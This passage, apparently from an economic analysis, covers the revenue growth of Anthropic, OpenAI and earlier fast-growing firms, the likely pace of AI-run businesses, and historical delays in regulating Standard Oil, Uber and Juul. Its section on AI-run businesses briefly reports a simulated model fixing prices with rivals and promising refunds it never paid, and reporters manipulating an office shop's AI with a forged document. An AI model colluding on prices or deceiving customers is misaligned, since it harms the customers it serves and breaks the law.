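You and Bye also add the two companies together, because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. Their combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024, doubling about every 7.4 months, and by a factor of 4.7 in 2025, doubling about every 5.4 months. If the pace of the first months of 2026 held for a year, it would grow by a factor of 7.5, doubling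 about every 4.1 months.

The pace seems to have slowed. You and Bye already suspected a slowdown in August, because the combined figure had nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took around four months to double again. They warn against taking such calculations literally, since the dates and amounts are uncertain. At the end of October, the combined figure was about $131 billion ($81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI), only a quarter more than in August. Depending on the exact date of the August total, that implies a doubling time of between six and nine months, close to the pace of 2024.

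Most of Anthropic's growth came from customers it already had. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers spent around nine times as much as a year earlier. New business also contributed, with the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rising from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the same year.

You and Bye link the acceleration of 2026 to coding agents, which became good enough around the end of 2025 for companies to use heavily. ChatGPT produced a similar jump in 2023, and OpenAI's growth then slowed to a tripling. On this account, AI revenue grows in bursts, each beginning when models become able to do a new kind of work and fading as the customers for that work sign up. Whether growth picks up again would then depend on how many such advances are left, which You and Bye leave open.

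### The fastest firms before them

Google's early revenue is a useful comparison, but its filings give different figures. Its first registration statement, *Form S-1* (2004), put revenue at $348 million for 2002 and $962 million for 2003. Later filings gave $440 million and $1,466 million for the same years because they included the money Google passed on to other companies whose websites carried the advertisements it sold.

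In the last quarter of 2004, Computerworld reported, Google had revenue of $1,032 million and passed $378 million of it to its partners. Between 2002 and 2003, Google's revenue had a doubling time of 8.2 months after subtracting payments to partners and 6.9 months before subtracting them.

The later, larger figures for Google's revenue are consistent with one another. Google's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* gives revenue of $559.8 million for the first half of 2003 and $1,351.8 million for the first half of 2004, a doubling time of 9.4 months. Revenue for all of 2004 was $3.2 billion, up 118%, a doubling time of 10.7 months. Publishers Weekly (2005) gives $19.1 million for 2000, so revenue doubled every six and a half months on average over the four years, though much faster at the beginning than at the end.

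Uber's revenue grew similarly fast at first. The prospectus for its 2019 share sale shows revenue of $495 million in 2014 and about $2 billion in 2015, a doubling time of six months. The doubling time then lengthened to about a year, with revenue reaching $7.9 billion in 2017, and growth slowed to 42% in 2018. Uber was able to grow this fast in a business that needs cars and drivers in every city partly because the drivers brought their own cars.

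Growth has been much slower once annual sales pass $10 billion. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI found only seven American companies in fifty years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest at seven years each, a doubling time of about 25 months, while Google took ten years.

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in the first ten months of 2026. This is not yet equivalent to the earlier companies' growth, which was measured in revenue earned over a full year. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Still, no earlier company grew nearly this fast at this size.

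The table converts the growth figures into doubling times. If a firm grows by a factor of G over m months, its doubling time in months is m × ln 2 ÷ ln G.

| Firm and period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 13.5 times | 3.2 months |
| Anthropic, first to second quarter of 2026 | 2.4 times | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.47 times | 5.4 months |
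| OpenAI, August 2025 to August 2026 (run rate) | about 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Anthropic and OpenAI combined, 2025 (run rate) | 4.7 times | 5.4 months |
| Google, 2003 to 2004 | 2.2 times | 10.7 months |
| Uber, 2014 to 2015 | 4.0 times | 6.0 months |
| Uber, 2016 to 2017 | 2.1 times | 11.5 months |
| Tesla and Meta, from $10 billion to $100 billion | 10 times in seven years | 25 months |

### Businesses that AI systems have run

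The best-documented AI-run business is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which Anthropic described in *Project Vend* (2025). For about a month in spring 2025, a Claude model chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with suppliers by email and answered customers on the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in business roles, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

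The shop lost money, starting with about $1,000 and finishing with less than $800. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model only noted the request for later. It stocked metal cubes after an employee asked for one as a joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. Staff persuaded it to give out discount codes, and it told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 1 April it announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

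Anthropic tried again with newer models and reported the results in December 2025. This time the shop had proper records of its stock and customers, and a second AI acted as chief executive. The shop also opened in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the model check prices and delivery times before it quoted a price. The AI chief executive helped less. It cut discounts, but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

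The shop also had legal trouble that a human manager might have avoided. The model was ready to agree in advance on a price for a large onion delivery, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage.

A version of the shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did worse. Reporters persuaded the AI to give its goods away, including a games console, and used a forged board document to get past its AI chief executive. The shop lost hundreds of dollars within weeks. Reporters having fun tested it more harshly than ordinary shoppers would, but a business with money in the bank would attract people with a stronger motive to deceive it than the reporters had.

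Simulations allow longer trials. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for months. The best model finished with about $2,200 on average, more than the single human who took the test. But every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. One model tried to report a $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime after it couldn't stop the charge.

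Later models earned considerably more. In early 2026 Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 did so partly by fixing prices with competing machines and promising refunds it did not pay. Hendrycks predicts this kind of behaviour in his argument about selection pressure, and here it appeared in a model told simply to maximise its bank balance.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Polsia, a start-up founded by Ben Cera, sells subscriptions to AI agents that plan a small online business, write its software and market it. The customer owns the business and can step in, but doesn't have to do much. Polsia's own sales show how many people will pay for the chance to own such a business, but they are weak evidence of how the businesses perform. A better measure is how much the customers' businesses sell to outsiders, and whether those sales last.

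Skyfall, another start-up, plans to develop an AI chief executive. It has published a test, *Mini Amusement Parks* (2025), in which people and AI agents each managed a simulated theme park, building rides, hiring staff and setting prices under uncertainty. People did 6.5 times as well as the best agents in the easy version and 9.8 times as well in the medium one. The agents were especially poor at planning over long periods.

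Most of these trials used models from 2025, and models have improved quickly since. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as product design, animation and data analysis. It measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the freelancers'. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice what its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored.

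An AI-run enterprise could therefore now do a large share of its own production, at least where the work is digital. It would still fail on more than half of such projects and would need a way to catch the failures before its customers did. The index also leaves out much of a manager's job. Each project comes with a brief from a human client, and the agent never has to decide which clients to pursue, what to charge or when to give up on a product. The office shops failed mostly at decisions like those.

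### Why managers limit growth, and why AI might lift the limit

*The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), by the economist Edith Penrose, explains why a successful company cannot expand as fast as it likes, even with willing lenders and plenty of customers. Someone has to plan the expansion, and people who already know the firm can do it best. New managers are of limited use until they have worked with the existing team for a while, and teaching them takes up the existing managers' time. The number of experienced managers at the start of a year therefore limits how much the firm can expand during that year. A firm that exceeds this limit becomes less efficient, because too many people who barely know one another are trying to run too many new things.

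This is now known as the Penrose effect. It limits how fast a business can grow but not its final size, because the new managers eventually learn the business and can plan the next expansion themselves. Suppose each experienced manager can train one newcomer at a time, and training takes a year. The management team can then at most double each year. If the business needs managers in proportion to its revenue, revenue cannot double much faster than that for long.

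The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that AI removes this limit, because a company could copy its best managers and teams instead of hiring. Each copy would start with everything the original knew, including practical knowledge that people pick up on the job and struggle to write down. Copies could also pool what they learn. In Penrose's terms, the training time would fall from a year to almost nothing.

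Wei Dai's argument about economies of scale concerned how large AI-run firms could become, while Patel's point about copying concerns how quickly they would grow. A firm could benefit from one effect without the other. A firm staffed by loyal copies might still expand slowly for lack of capital, and a quickly copied business might still become unmanageable at some size.

Penrose's account helps identify weaknesses in copying. In her account, experienced managers are valuable because they know their firm and its circumstances, but a copy has only the original's experience. When the firm enters a new country or line of business, none of the copies has experience of it, and somebody still has to learn by trying. The copies also share the original's faults. If customers can talk a model into giving discounts, the same trick will work in a thousand shops at once, whereas a thousand human managers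 would not all fall for it.

More fundamentally, a shortage of managers may not be what limits the fastest firms' growth. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and, at the third quarter's rate, annual revenue of about $12.8 million per employee. Google, which was also growing unusually fast in 2004, had 3,021 employees that year and revenue of about $1.1 million per employee. Part of the difference is that Anthropic spends most of its revenue on computing and counts the full price of cloud sales as revenue. Still, a company that sells access to software can add a great deal of revenue with few additional managers. Anthropic's immediate shortage in 2026 seems to have been of computing power, for which it was paying well over the usual price.

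If so, AI managers would not make a company like Anthropic grow much faster. They would help more in businesses that need many people to supervise other people, such as accounting, customer support, design and much consulting work, all of which agents can do from a data centre. Restaurants and hospitals also need many managers, but even with copies of a good one, they would soon run out of buildings and staff.

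### What else limits growth

An enterprise with AI workers expands by buying computing power, which can be expensive. Anthropic's accounts show that in the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. This was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

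Long-term contracts are cheaper but risky. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due within a year of September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it does not use.

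An AI-run design agency would need far less computing power than a company that trains its own models. But it would buy from the same suppliers, and in a shortage it would have to outbid much larger customers.

A business that cannot borrow or sell shares has to fund its growth from profits. Let m be its profit on each dollar of revenue and k the capital it needs for each dollar of annual revenue. If it reinvests all its profits, its revenue can grow at a continuous rate of m/k a year and double in 0.69 × k/m years. A shop with a profit margin of 10% that needs 25 cents of stock and equipment for each dollar of annual sales would double in about 21 months. To double every three months at the same margin, it would have to need less than 4 cents of stock and equipment for each dollar of annual sales.

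Some online businesses need little capital. The rest need investors, as did Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Investors may be reluctant at first to give such sums to an AI manager with no human in charge, but one year of good profits might change their minds.

The AI running the shop in Anthropic's office could not restock the shelves itself. A firm that makes or moves things needs premises, machines and people, and planning permission and delivery times do not depend on how clever its manager is. Uber relies on equipment that other people own, which suggests a way around this limit. An AI-run enterprise could similarly hire contractors and rent warehouse space, and grow as fast as it found willing suppliers.

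Growth depends on finding customers and keeping the trust of the companies a business sells through. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of its revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. Competition also slows revenue growth, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. An AI-run enterprise would similarly depend on marketplaces and payment companies that can drop it, and it would have less of a reputation to reassure them.

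In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does at tasks with a checkable answer and at open-ended tasks, which make up most of the work of running a company.

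A firm that was AI-run from its first day would avoid part of this, since it would have no old departments to reorganise and no staff to persuade. Its customers, banks and insurers would still be human organisations with their own habits, though these can change quickly when there is a reason. Anthropic's existing customers raised their spending about ninefold in a year, and many of them were large companies, which are usually slow to change. But they were buying a tool for their own programmers and could check its work. Letting an unknown AI-run firm handle their payroll would require more trust.

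Market size limits how long a company can keep growing this fast. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, at $100 billion a year, is around one-thousandth of the world economy, according to You and Bye. If Anthropic's revenue alone kept doubling every 3.2 months from $81 billion, it would exceed today's world economy in less than three years, so its growth rate has to fall well before then. Smaller firms have more room to grow. An AI-run enterprise with revenue of $10 million in a market worth $1 billion could double every three months for about 20 months before its revenue equalled the whole market.

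How much each limit matters depends on the size of the firm. A very small AI-run enterprise mainly lacks customers and trust. A large one would be more likely to run short of computing power and room to grow in its market. In between, there may be a period when a firm has proved itself, needs little capital, and mainly needs more competent managers, which it can get by copying an AI one. If AI management can produce unusually fast growth at any stage, it is probably this one.

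### Three scenarios

No AI-run enterprise has yet grown large enough to provide a measured growth rate, so the calculations in later sections assume three rates, all for an exceptionally successful firm. Most AI-run enterprises, like most new businesses, will stay small or fail, and authorities will have little reason to restrain them.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Closest measured case |
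|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 months | 16 times | 256 times | Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
| Middle | 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | Uber, 2014 to 2015; Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026 |
| Slow | 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | Google, 2003 to 2004; Uber, 2016 to 2017 |

The fast scenario is plausible for a year or so, and for longer only if the firm starts very small. Anthropic kept up that pace for about a year, helped by a sudden improvement in its product and enormous outside funding. An AI-run enterprise might match that pace by selling a digital service that needs little capital and lets customers sign up without talking to anyone.

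The middle scenario has better support over several years. Google averaged nearly this pace from 2000 to 2004, and Anthropic and OpenAI together exceeded it in 2025. Humans managed all three companies, so the scenario does not depend on Patel being right about copying.

Annual growth of over 100% is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to You and Bye. A company that doubles its revenue every twelve months grows by exactly 100% a year. A firm could grow that fast even with scarce human managers, expensive computing power and cautious customers, as Google and Uber did under the limits of their own time.

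## How much a firm grows while a case is pending

A firm's growth multiple is its size when a restraint binds it, divided by its size when the enforcement delay began. Since a firm that doubles every D months reaches S × 2^(L/D) after L months, dividing by its starting size S gives:

growth multiple = 2^(L/D)

The starting size cancels out, so the multiple depends only on how many doubling times fit into the delay.

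The table applies this to the three growth scenarios. Six months is slightly shorter than a US merger lawsuit, 12 months is about the length of a significant US merger investigation, and 45 months is the shorter of the two published averages for an EU antitrust prohibition. The results illustrate what each assumed rate implies and are not forecasts for any firm.

| Enforcement delay | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
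|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 45 months | 32,768 (more than any market could hold) | 181 (possible only from a small start) | 13.5 |

If revenue doubled every three months for 45 months, a firm that started with $10 million would reach $328 billion, and one that started with a little over $3 billion would outgrow the world economy. Doubling every six months would multiply revenue by 181, which is less implausible. Google's revenue grew about 167-fold between 2000 and 2004, but from only $19 million. Growing 181-fold would take a firm from $10 billion to $1.8 trillion, far more than any company's revenue.

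Shortening the delay by one doubling time halves the multiple by which a firm grows while its case is pending. If a firm doubles every six months, a reform that saves six months halves the firm's size when the restraint takes effect, whether the original delay was 12 months or 45.

Long delays also magnify any error in the doubling time. Over 45 months, a firm that doubles every five months grows 512-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows 86-fold. Measured doubling times are often less certain than that. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) compares Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of 3.3 months. Growth since the previous quarter implies 5.4 months. Over a 45-month delay, revenue would grow about 12,000-fold at the first rate and about 320-fold at the second.

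### The market's ceiling

A simple model of how growth slows as a firm runs out of new customers is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out like constant doubling and then levels off at a ceiling. If K is the ceiling, the firm's size after t months is:

K ÷ (1 + (K/S − 1) × 2^(−t/D))

D is now the doubling time while the firm is still small compared with its market. The firm adds the most revenue per month when it reaches half of K, and less each month after that.

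A hypothetical firm has revenue of $10 million, which initially doubles every three months, and it could eventually win all of a market worth $1 billion a year.

| Months of delay | Revenue with constant doubling | Revenue with a $1 billion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $40 million | $39 million |
| 12 | $160 million | $139 million |
| 24 | $2.6 billion | $721 million |
| 30 | $10.2 billion | $912 million |
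| 45 | $328 billion | $997 million |

The ceiling hardly matters for the first year, but after 45 months it has reduced the fast firm's growth from 32,768-fold to just under 100-fold. The middle firm, with a doubling time of six months, would have grown about 65-fold in the same market. The fast firm therefore ends up only about one and a half times as large as the middle one, whereas it would have been 181 times as large under constant doubling.

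For a firm growing this fast, cutting the delay from 45 months to 24 may do little to limit its size. The firm would be only 28% smaller when the restraint takes effect, because it would already have most of the market by then. Cutting the delay to 12 months would leave it 86% smaller.

The firm still does damage in the later months. In this example it earns about $460 million in revenue over the first 24 months and about $1.6 billion over the next 21, although it grows by only 38% in that second period. Meanwhile, customers adapt their systems to the firm, and rivals that have lost most of their sales may close. The growth multiple doesn't measure this entrenchment, which makes a late remedy harder to carry out for the reasons Collingridge gave.

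A ceiling can also rise. The bursts of AI revenue growth that You and Bye describe are stacked S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. If Dwarkesh Patel is right that an AI-run enterprise could copy its managers, such a firm might enter neighbouring markets quickly and cheaply. Its ceiling would then be the combined size of all the markets it could enter.

### How early an authority would have to start

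The formula also works in reverse. Suppose an authority wants a restraint to bind before a firm's revenue reaches some limit M. It has to start when the firm's size is:

M ÷ 2^(L/D)

With a delay of 45 months and a doubling time of six months, the authority has to start when the firm's revenue is 1/181 of the limit M. If the limit is $10 billion, that is about $55 million. For a firm that doubles every year it is about $740 million, and for one that doubles every three months it is about $305,000, roughly the sales of a small shop. If the delay were only 12 months, the authority would have to start at $2.5 billion, $5 billion and $625 million respectively.

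A case can start somewhat later when saturation is included, because the firm's growth slows as it fills the market. If M is half the market, the logistic curve puts the starting point at 1/91 of M instead of 1/181, which is still very early.

A low size trigger catches many firms that will never become large. *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes* (Axtell, 2001) found that firm sizes follow Zipf's law, meaning the probability that a firm is larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size. A trigger 181 times lower therefore catches about 181 times as many firms.

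Economists dispute how well Zipf's law fits firm sizes. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, tested it on confidential US Census data covering nearly all private employers outside farming. They reproduced Axtell's result with his method, fitting a straight line to 13 grouped data points, but they consider the method unreliable. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of firm size follows a bell curve, fitted the data better, even among most of the largest firms. A mixture of the two kinds of distribution fitted better still. The published version, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023), again favours alternatives to Zipf's law. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) lists support for the law from several countries, but finds that a lognormal sometimes fits better.

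This dispute matters less than it might seem for estimating the burden of a low trigger, because one can count the firms directly. In 1997, according to figures from Kondo and colleagues, about 800 US firms had at least 10,000 employees and about 210,000 had at least 50. A threshold of 50 employees would therefore have covered about 260 times as many firms as a threshold of 10,000. Zipf's law predicts 200 times as many, so the estimate of 181 is, if anything, too low.

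A trigger based on employees would not work in the fastest scenario. Dividing 10,000 employees by 32,768 gives about a third of a person, so the trigger would cover every employer in the country. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 5.58 million US firms with 1 to 499 employees in 2023.

An AI-run enterprise might have no employees, so revenue is a more sensible measure of its size than employment. Zipf's law seems to hold for revenue too. In Axtell's preprint, *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (2001), the number of firms falls with revenue at almost the same rate as with employment. Adding the 15.5 million American businesses that had no employees in 1997 barely changed the pattern. Those businesses took in nearly $600 billion in total, or less than $40,000 each on average, so even a modest revenue threshold would leave out most of them.

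Whether 181 times as many firms is too many depends on what the trigger does. American agencies, whose second requests numbered 41 in a year, could not investigate 100,000 firms, but they could require that many to file a short form each quarter. Limiting the trigger to AI-run enterprises would greatly reduce the number, but someone would have to decide which firms are AI-run, and that will not always be obvious.

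### Triggers based on growth

A low size trigger is wasteful because most small firms grow slowly or not at all, and an authority has plenty of time to deal with them later. The authority could instead act when a firm's projected size, S × 2^(L/D), exceeds the limit M. With a limit of $10 billion and a delay of 45 months, a firm with revenue of $500 million that doubles every two years has a projected size of $1.8 billion, so the authority could wait. A firm with revenue of $60 million that doubles every six months has a projected size of almost $11 billion, so the authority would need to act now.

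A growth trigger works only if past growth predicts future growth. The French economist Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 that a firm's growth rate is independent of both its size and its earlier growth. If he was entirely right, the trigger would only pick out firms that had recently been lucky.

In *Scaling behavior in economics*, Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues tested part of this on all publicly traded American manufacturers from 1974 to 1993. As Gibrat expected, average growth did not depend noticeably on size. But growth rates varied more among small firms, with a spread proportional to firm size raised to the power of about −0.2. Firms 181 times smaller than M would therefore have a spread about 2.8 times as wide. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) found a similar pattern among 24,233 firms. The average volatility of growth was 1.218 in the smallest size group and 0.219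 in the largest.

The wider spread of growth rates among small firms produces far more false alarms. Amaral and colleagues found that growth rates roughly follow a tent-shaped curve, which has more extreme values than a bell curve. If average growth is zero and σ is the spread, the share of firms that at least double in a year is ½ × e^(−0.98/σ). If σ is 0.2 for firms near M, about 0.4% of them double. Among firms 181 times smaller, σ is about 0.57 and the share is about 9%. Since there are also far more small firms, a trigger set at annual doubling could flag thousands of them every year. The true numbers may be higher, because the real distribution had more extreme values than the curve.

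Most of the flagged firms would soon slow down. Esteve-Pérez, Pieri and Rodriguez (2020), in *One swallow does not make a summer*, followed Spanish manufacturers with more than ten employees from 1991 to 2015. About half had at least one episode of high growth, and 75% of those episodes did not continue into the next period. Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2015), in *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?*, found that fast-growing Swedish firms were also very unlikely to repeat their growth and had often performed poorly beforehand.

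The longer one of the Spanish firms had kept growing, the more likely it was to continue. An authority could therefore avoid most false alarms by waiting for a second year of fast growth before acting. But waiting adds to the enforcement delay. In that extra year, a firm that doubles every six months quadruples, and one that doubles every three months grows 16-fold.

Quarterly figures would shorten the wait but make the measurement less reliable. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026), OpenAI's revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, a doubling time of about a year. In the next quarter the doubling time fell to about five months. A trigger set at a six-month doubling time would not have applied to the company in August but would have in November, although its revenue had roughly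 tripled over the year.

A minimum size reduces noise by excluding firms whose sales can double with one new customer. But if enforcement takes 45 months, the minimum has to be very low or the authority will start too late, and growth rates are least informative for very small firms. If enforcement took 12 months, the authority could wait until a firm that doubles every six months had reached a quarter of M. At that size, the spread of growth rates would be only about a third wider than at M, and about 1% of firms would double in a year by chance. Faster enforcement therefore makes a growth trigger more accurate and gives the authority more time.

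### How far the assumptions hold

A constant growth rate is the least realistic assumption. If OpenAI had kept growing at its 2023 pace, its annualised revenue would have risen from $2 billion at the end of that year to almost $130 billion by August 2025. The actual figure was $13 billion, according to Epoch AI.

You and Bye describe how a maturing AI company's growth might slow, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% and finally 20–30%. If each stage lasted a year, the company would grow about 11-fold in 45 months, compared with 62-fold if it kept tripling. An authority is also most likely to notice a firm when it is growing fastest, so a projection based on its growth rate at that time will usually be too high.

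A forecast extrapolated from past growth can also be too low. Before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Epoch AI warned that extrapolating such trends was an aggressive way to forecast, and said Anthropic's growth might already be slowing, from ten times a year to seven. Anthropic's run rate then rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, equivalent to about 14 times a year.

Size is also an imperfect measure of harm. A firm can grow quickly without gaining market power if its market grows just as quickly. If the market doubles every E months, the firm's share grows by a factor of 2^(L/D − L/E). A firm that doubles every six months in a market that doubles every 12 would grow by a factor of 181 over 45 months, but its share would grow by a factor of only 13.5. Since AI companies have been growing together, their revenue growth overstates how much each has gained on the others. The case against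 Meta shows that a company can get larger while its share of attention falls.

Some harms depend little on a firm's size. A small AI-run shop that fixes prices with its neighbours breaks the law at any revenue, and its customers lose money from the first day. If harm instead rises in proportion to revenue, and revenue is still doubling at a constant rate, about half the harm during a long delay occurs in the last doubling time, so an order that arrives one doubling time sooner would prevent about half the harm. Once a firm has filled its market, harm builds up at a steady rate, and each month saved prevents about the same amount.

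How much a firm grows during a case matters most when a remedy cannot undo the effects of that growth. A court can order a large firm to end an exclusive contract as easily as it can order a small firm to, and a fine set as a share of revenue grows with the firm. An AI-run enterprise might be easier to shrink than a human-run one, since it can shut down copies of its AI workers without laying anyone off. But its customers would still have to find another supplier, and a court cannot restore rivals that have closed.

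## How quickly regulators acted against fast-growing firms in the past

Authorities have taken between four months and more than twenty years to place a first binding restraint on a fast-growing firm. Standard Oil, Uber in New York and the e-cigarette maker Juul grew for years before an order limited them. Opposition to Napster, Facebook's planned Libra currency, Ant Group and ChatGPT in Italy took effect much faster, although Ant had already been growing for a long time.

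These are famous cases chosen for contrast, so they cannot show how often authorities act in time. They also underrepresent firms that a regulator stopped in their first month, which usually leave little history to study, and fast-growing firms that needed no restraint, which few people write about.

The start of the enforcement delay is hard to date because people disagree about when a firm's growth first called for action. It is easier to establish when the firm launched, when it first faced formal action (such as a lawsuit, summons, demand for documents or proposed law) and when it first became subject to a binding restraint.

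### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in January 1870. Its share of American oil refining grew from roughly 10% that year to about 90% ten years later. In 1872 it bought 22 of the 26 other refiners in Cleveland within a few weeks, and it used the volume of oil it shipped to obtain secret discounts from the railways.

Pennsylvania acted first, in April 1879, when a grand jury indicted Rockefeller and several colleagues for conspiring to monopolise the oil trade. The producers behind the case settled with him in 1880. Ohio's attorney general sued Standard Oil of Ohio in 1890, on the narrow ground that it had broken its state charter by handing control to trustees in New York. In March 1892 the state's supreme court ordered the company to leave the trust. The trustees took years to wind the trust up, and the same few men kept control of the businesses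 through their shares. In 1899 they regrouped the businesses under a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was more favourable.

The Justice Department sued Standard Oil under the Sherman Act in November 1906. The Supreme Court upheld the break-up in May 1911, and the company split into 34 companies later that year. By then its share of refining had fallen to about 64%, partly because rivals such as Gulf and Texaco had grown on newly discovered oil in Texas.

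Most of the 41 years between Standard Oil's founding and its break-up passed before the federal government sued. There was no federal antitrust statute for the first 20 years, and the government did not enforce the new one against the company for another 16. The successful suit then took four and a half years, about as long as the modern cases against Microsoft and Google.

### Uber in New York

Uber started in New York in May 2011. The city capped the number of yellow taxis by selling a limited number of permits, called medallions, but it did not cap other for-hire vehicles. Uber's cars needed licences, which the city issued freely.

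In July 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to limit the growth of for-hire fleets while the city studied traffic. Uber ran advertisements against him and added a view to its app showing the long waits customers could expect under his plan. He dropped the proposal within weeks. Axios' *NYC votes to cap ride-hailing cars and set minimum driver wage* (2018) attributes the retreat to pushback from the ride-hailing companies.

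City officials later said that the for-hire fleet grew from 63,000 vehicles to more than 100,000 over the next three years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NYC moves to regulate app-based ride services with cap on vehicles*. That is a growth multiple of 1.6, but it includes traditional car services. The taxi commission's figures for Uber, Lyft and similar services alone rose from 12,600 vehicles to more than 80,000, according to Courthouse News Service. That is a multiple of 6.3, or a doubling time of about 14 months. Since the app fleet grew by far more than the total, tens of thousands of ordinary car-service vehicles must have joined the apps or left the trade.

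On 8 August 2018 the council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new licences for a year. Until then, about 2,000 new vehicles a month had been reaching the streets, according to the New York City Office of the Mayor's *Mayor de Blasio Puts Into Effect For-Hire Vehicle Cruising Cap* (2019). The pause worked immediately because the city only had to stop issuing licences. However, it removed no cars, so the fleet stayed at its new size.

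The city extended the pause in August 2019 and added a rule limiting how long drivers could cruise Manhattan without a passenger. The mayor declared a "substantial need", which brought both into force five days after the taxi commission approved them. A state court struck down the cruising rule that December.

New York's 2018 cap on ride-hail vehicles was much like the one proposed in 2015, and it still suited the market. The size of the fleet and public opinion of it had changed. The Daily Economy's *Regulating Yesterday's Market*, though, uses the case as an example of rules that arrive after the market they were meant for has changed. Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* reports that the council's speaker, Corey Johnson, admitted that blocking the first proposal had been a mistake. Bruce Schaller, a local transport expert, said he had also opposed the first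 cap because the city had only 15,000 ride-hail vehicles at the time.

### Juul

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been trying to regulate e-cigarettes for seven years when Juul appeared. In 2008 it began stopping shipments at the border as unapproved drug products. Two distributors sued, and the courts held that the agency had to treat e-cigarettes as tobacco products under a 2009 law. That law covered only cigarettes and a few similar products, so the FDA needed a new rule to extend it to e-cigarettes.

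Public health lawyer Mark Gottlieb (not Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019) estimates in *Regulation of E-Cigarettes in the United States* (2019) that global e-cigarette sales grew about tenfold between the first seizures and 2011, when the FDA stopped contesting the case. The agency proposed its rule in 2014, and the rule took effect in August 2016.

Juul had gone on sale in June 2015. Under the new rule, e-cigarettes needed FDA authorisation, but the agency let products already on the market stay there while their makers prepared applications. It first gave them about three years, then extended this to six in 2017. The agency therefore let Juul expand without the authorisation the law required.

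Juul's share of e-cigarette sales in conventional shops rose from 9% in June 2017 to 77% in December 2018, according to *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?*. That share doubled about every six months, so Juul's sales in those shops grew even faster if the market was expanding. The same article cites an estimate that Juul had 30% of the whole vaping market, which includes specialist shops and online sellers. *The youth e-cigarette epidemic* reports that Juul's US net revenue was $1.3 billion in 2018 and that e-cigarette use among high school students rose from 11.7% to 20.8% in one year.

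The FDA demanded documents from Juul in April 2018 and seized more from its headquarters that autumn. Paediatricians and public health groups had sued over the long extension of the application deadline, and they won. The deadline fell on 9 September 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to ECigarette Regulation*). The FDA then took 21 months to decide, and ordered every Juul product off the market on 23 June 2022.

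On 24 June 2022, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit suspended the FDA's day-old order against Juul to gain time to consider the company's request for a longer stay (*Juul Labs, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, 2022). Less than two weeks later, the FDA suspended its own order, saying that some of the science needed another look. It withdrew the order in June 2024, partly because of new court decisions about other manufacturers (FDA, 2024). In July 2025, it authorised the Juul device and its tobacco and menthol pods.

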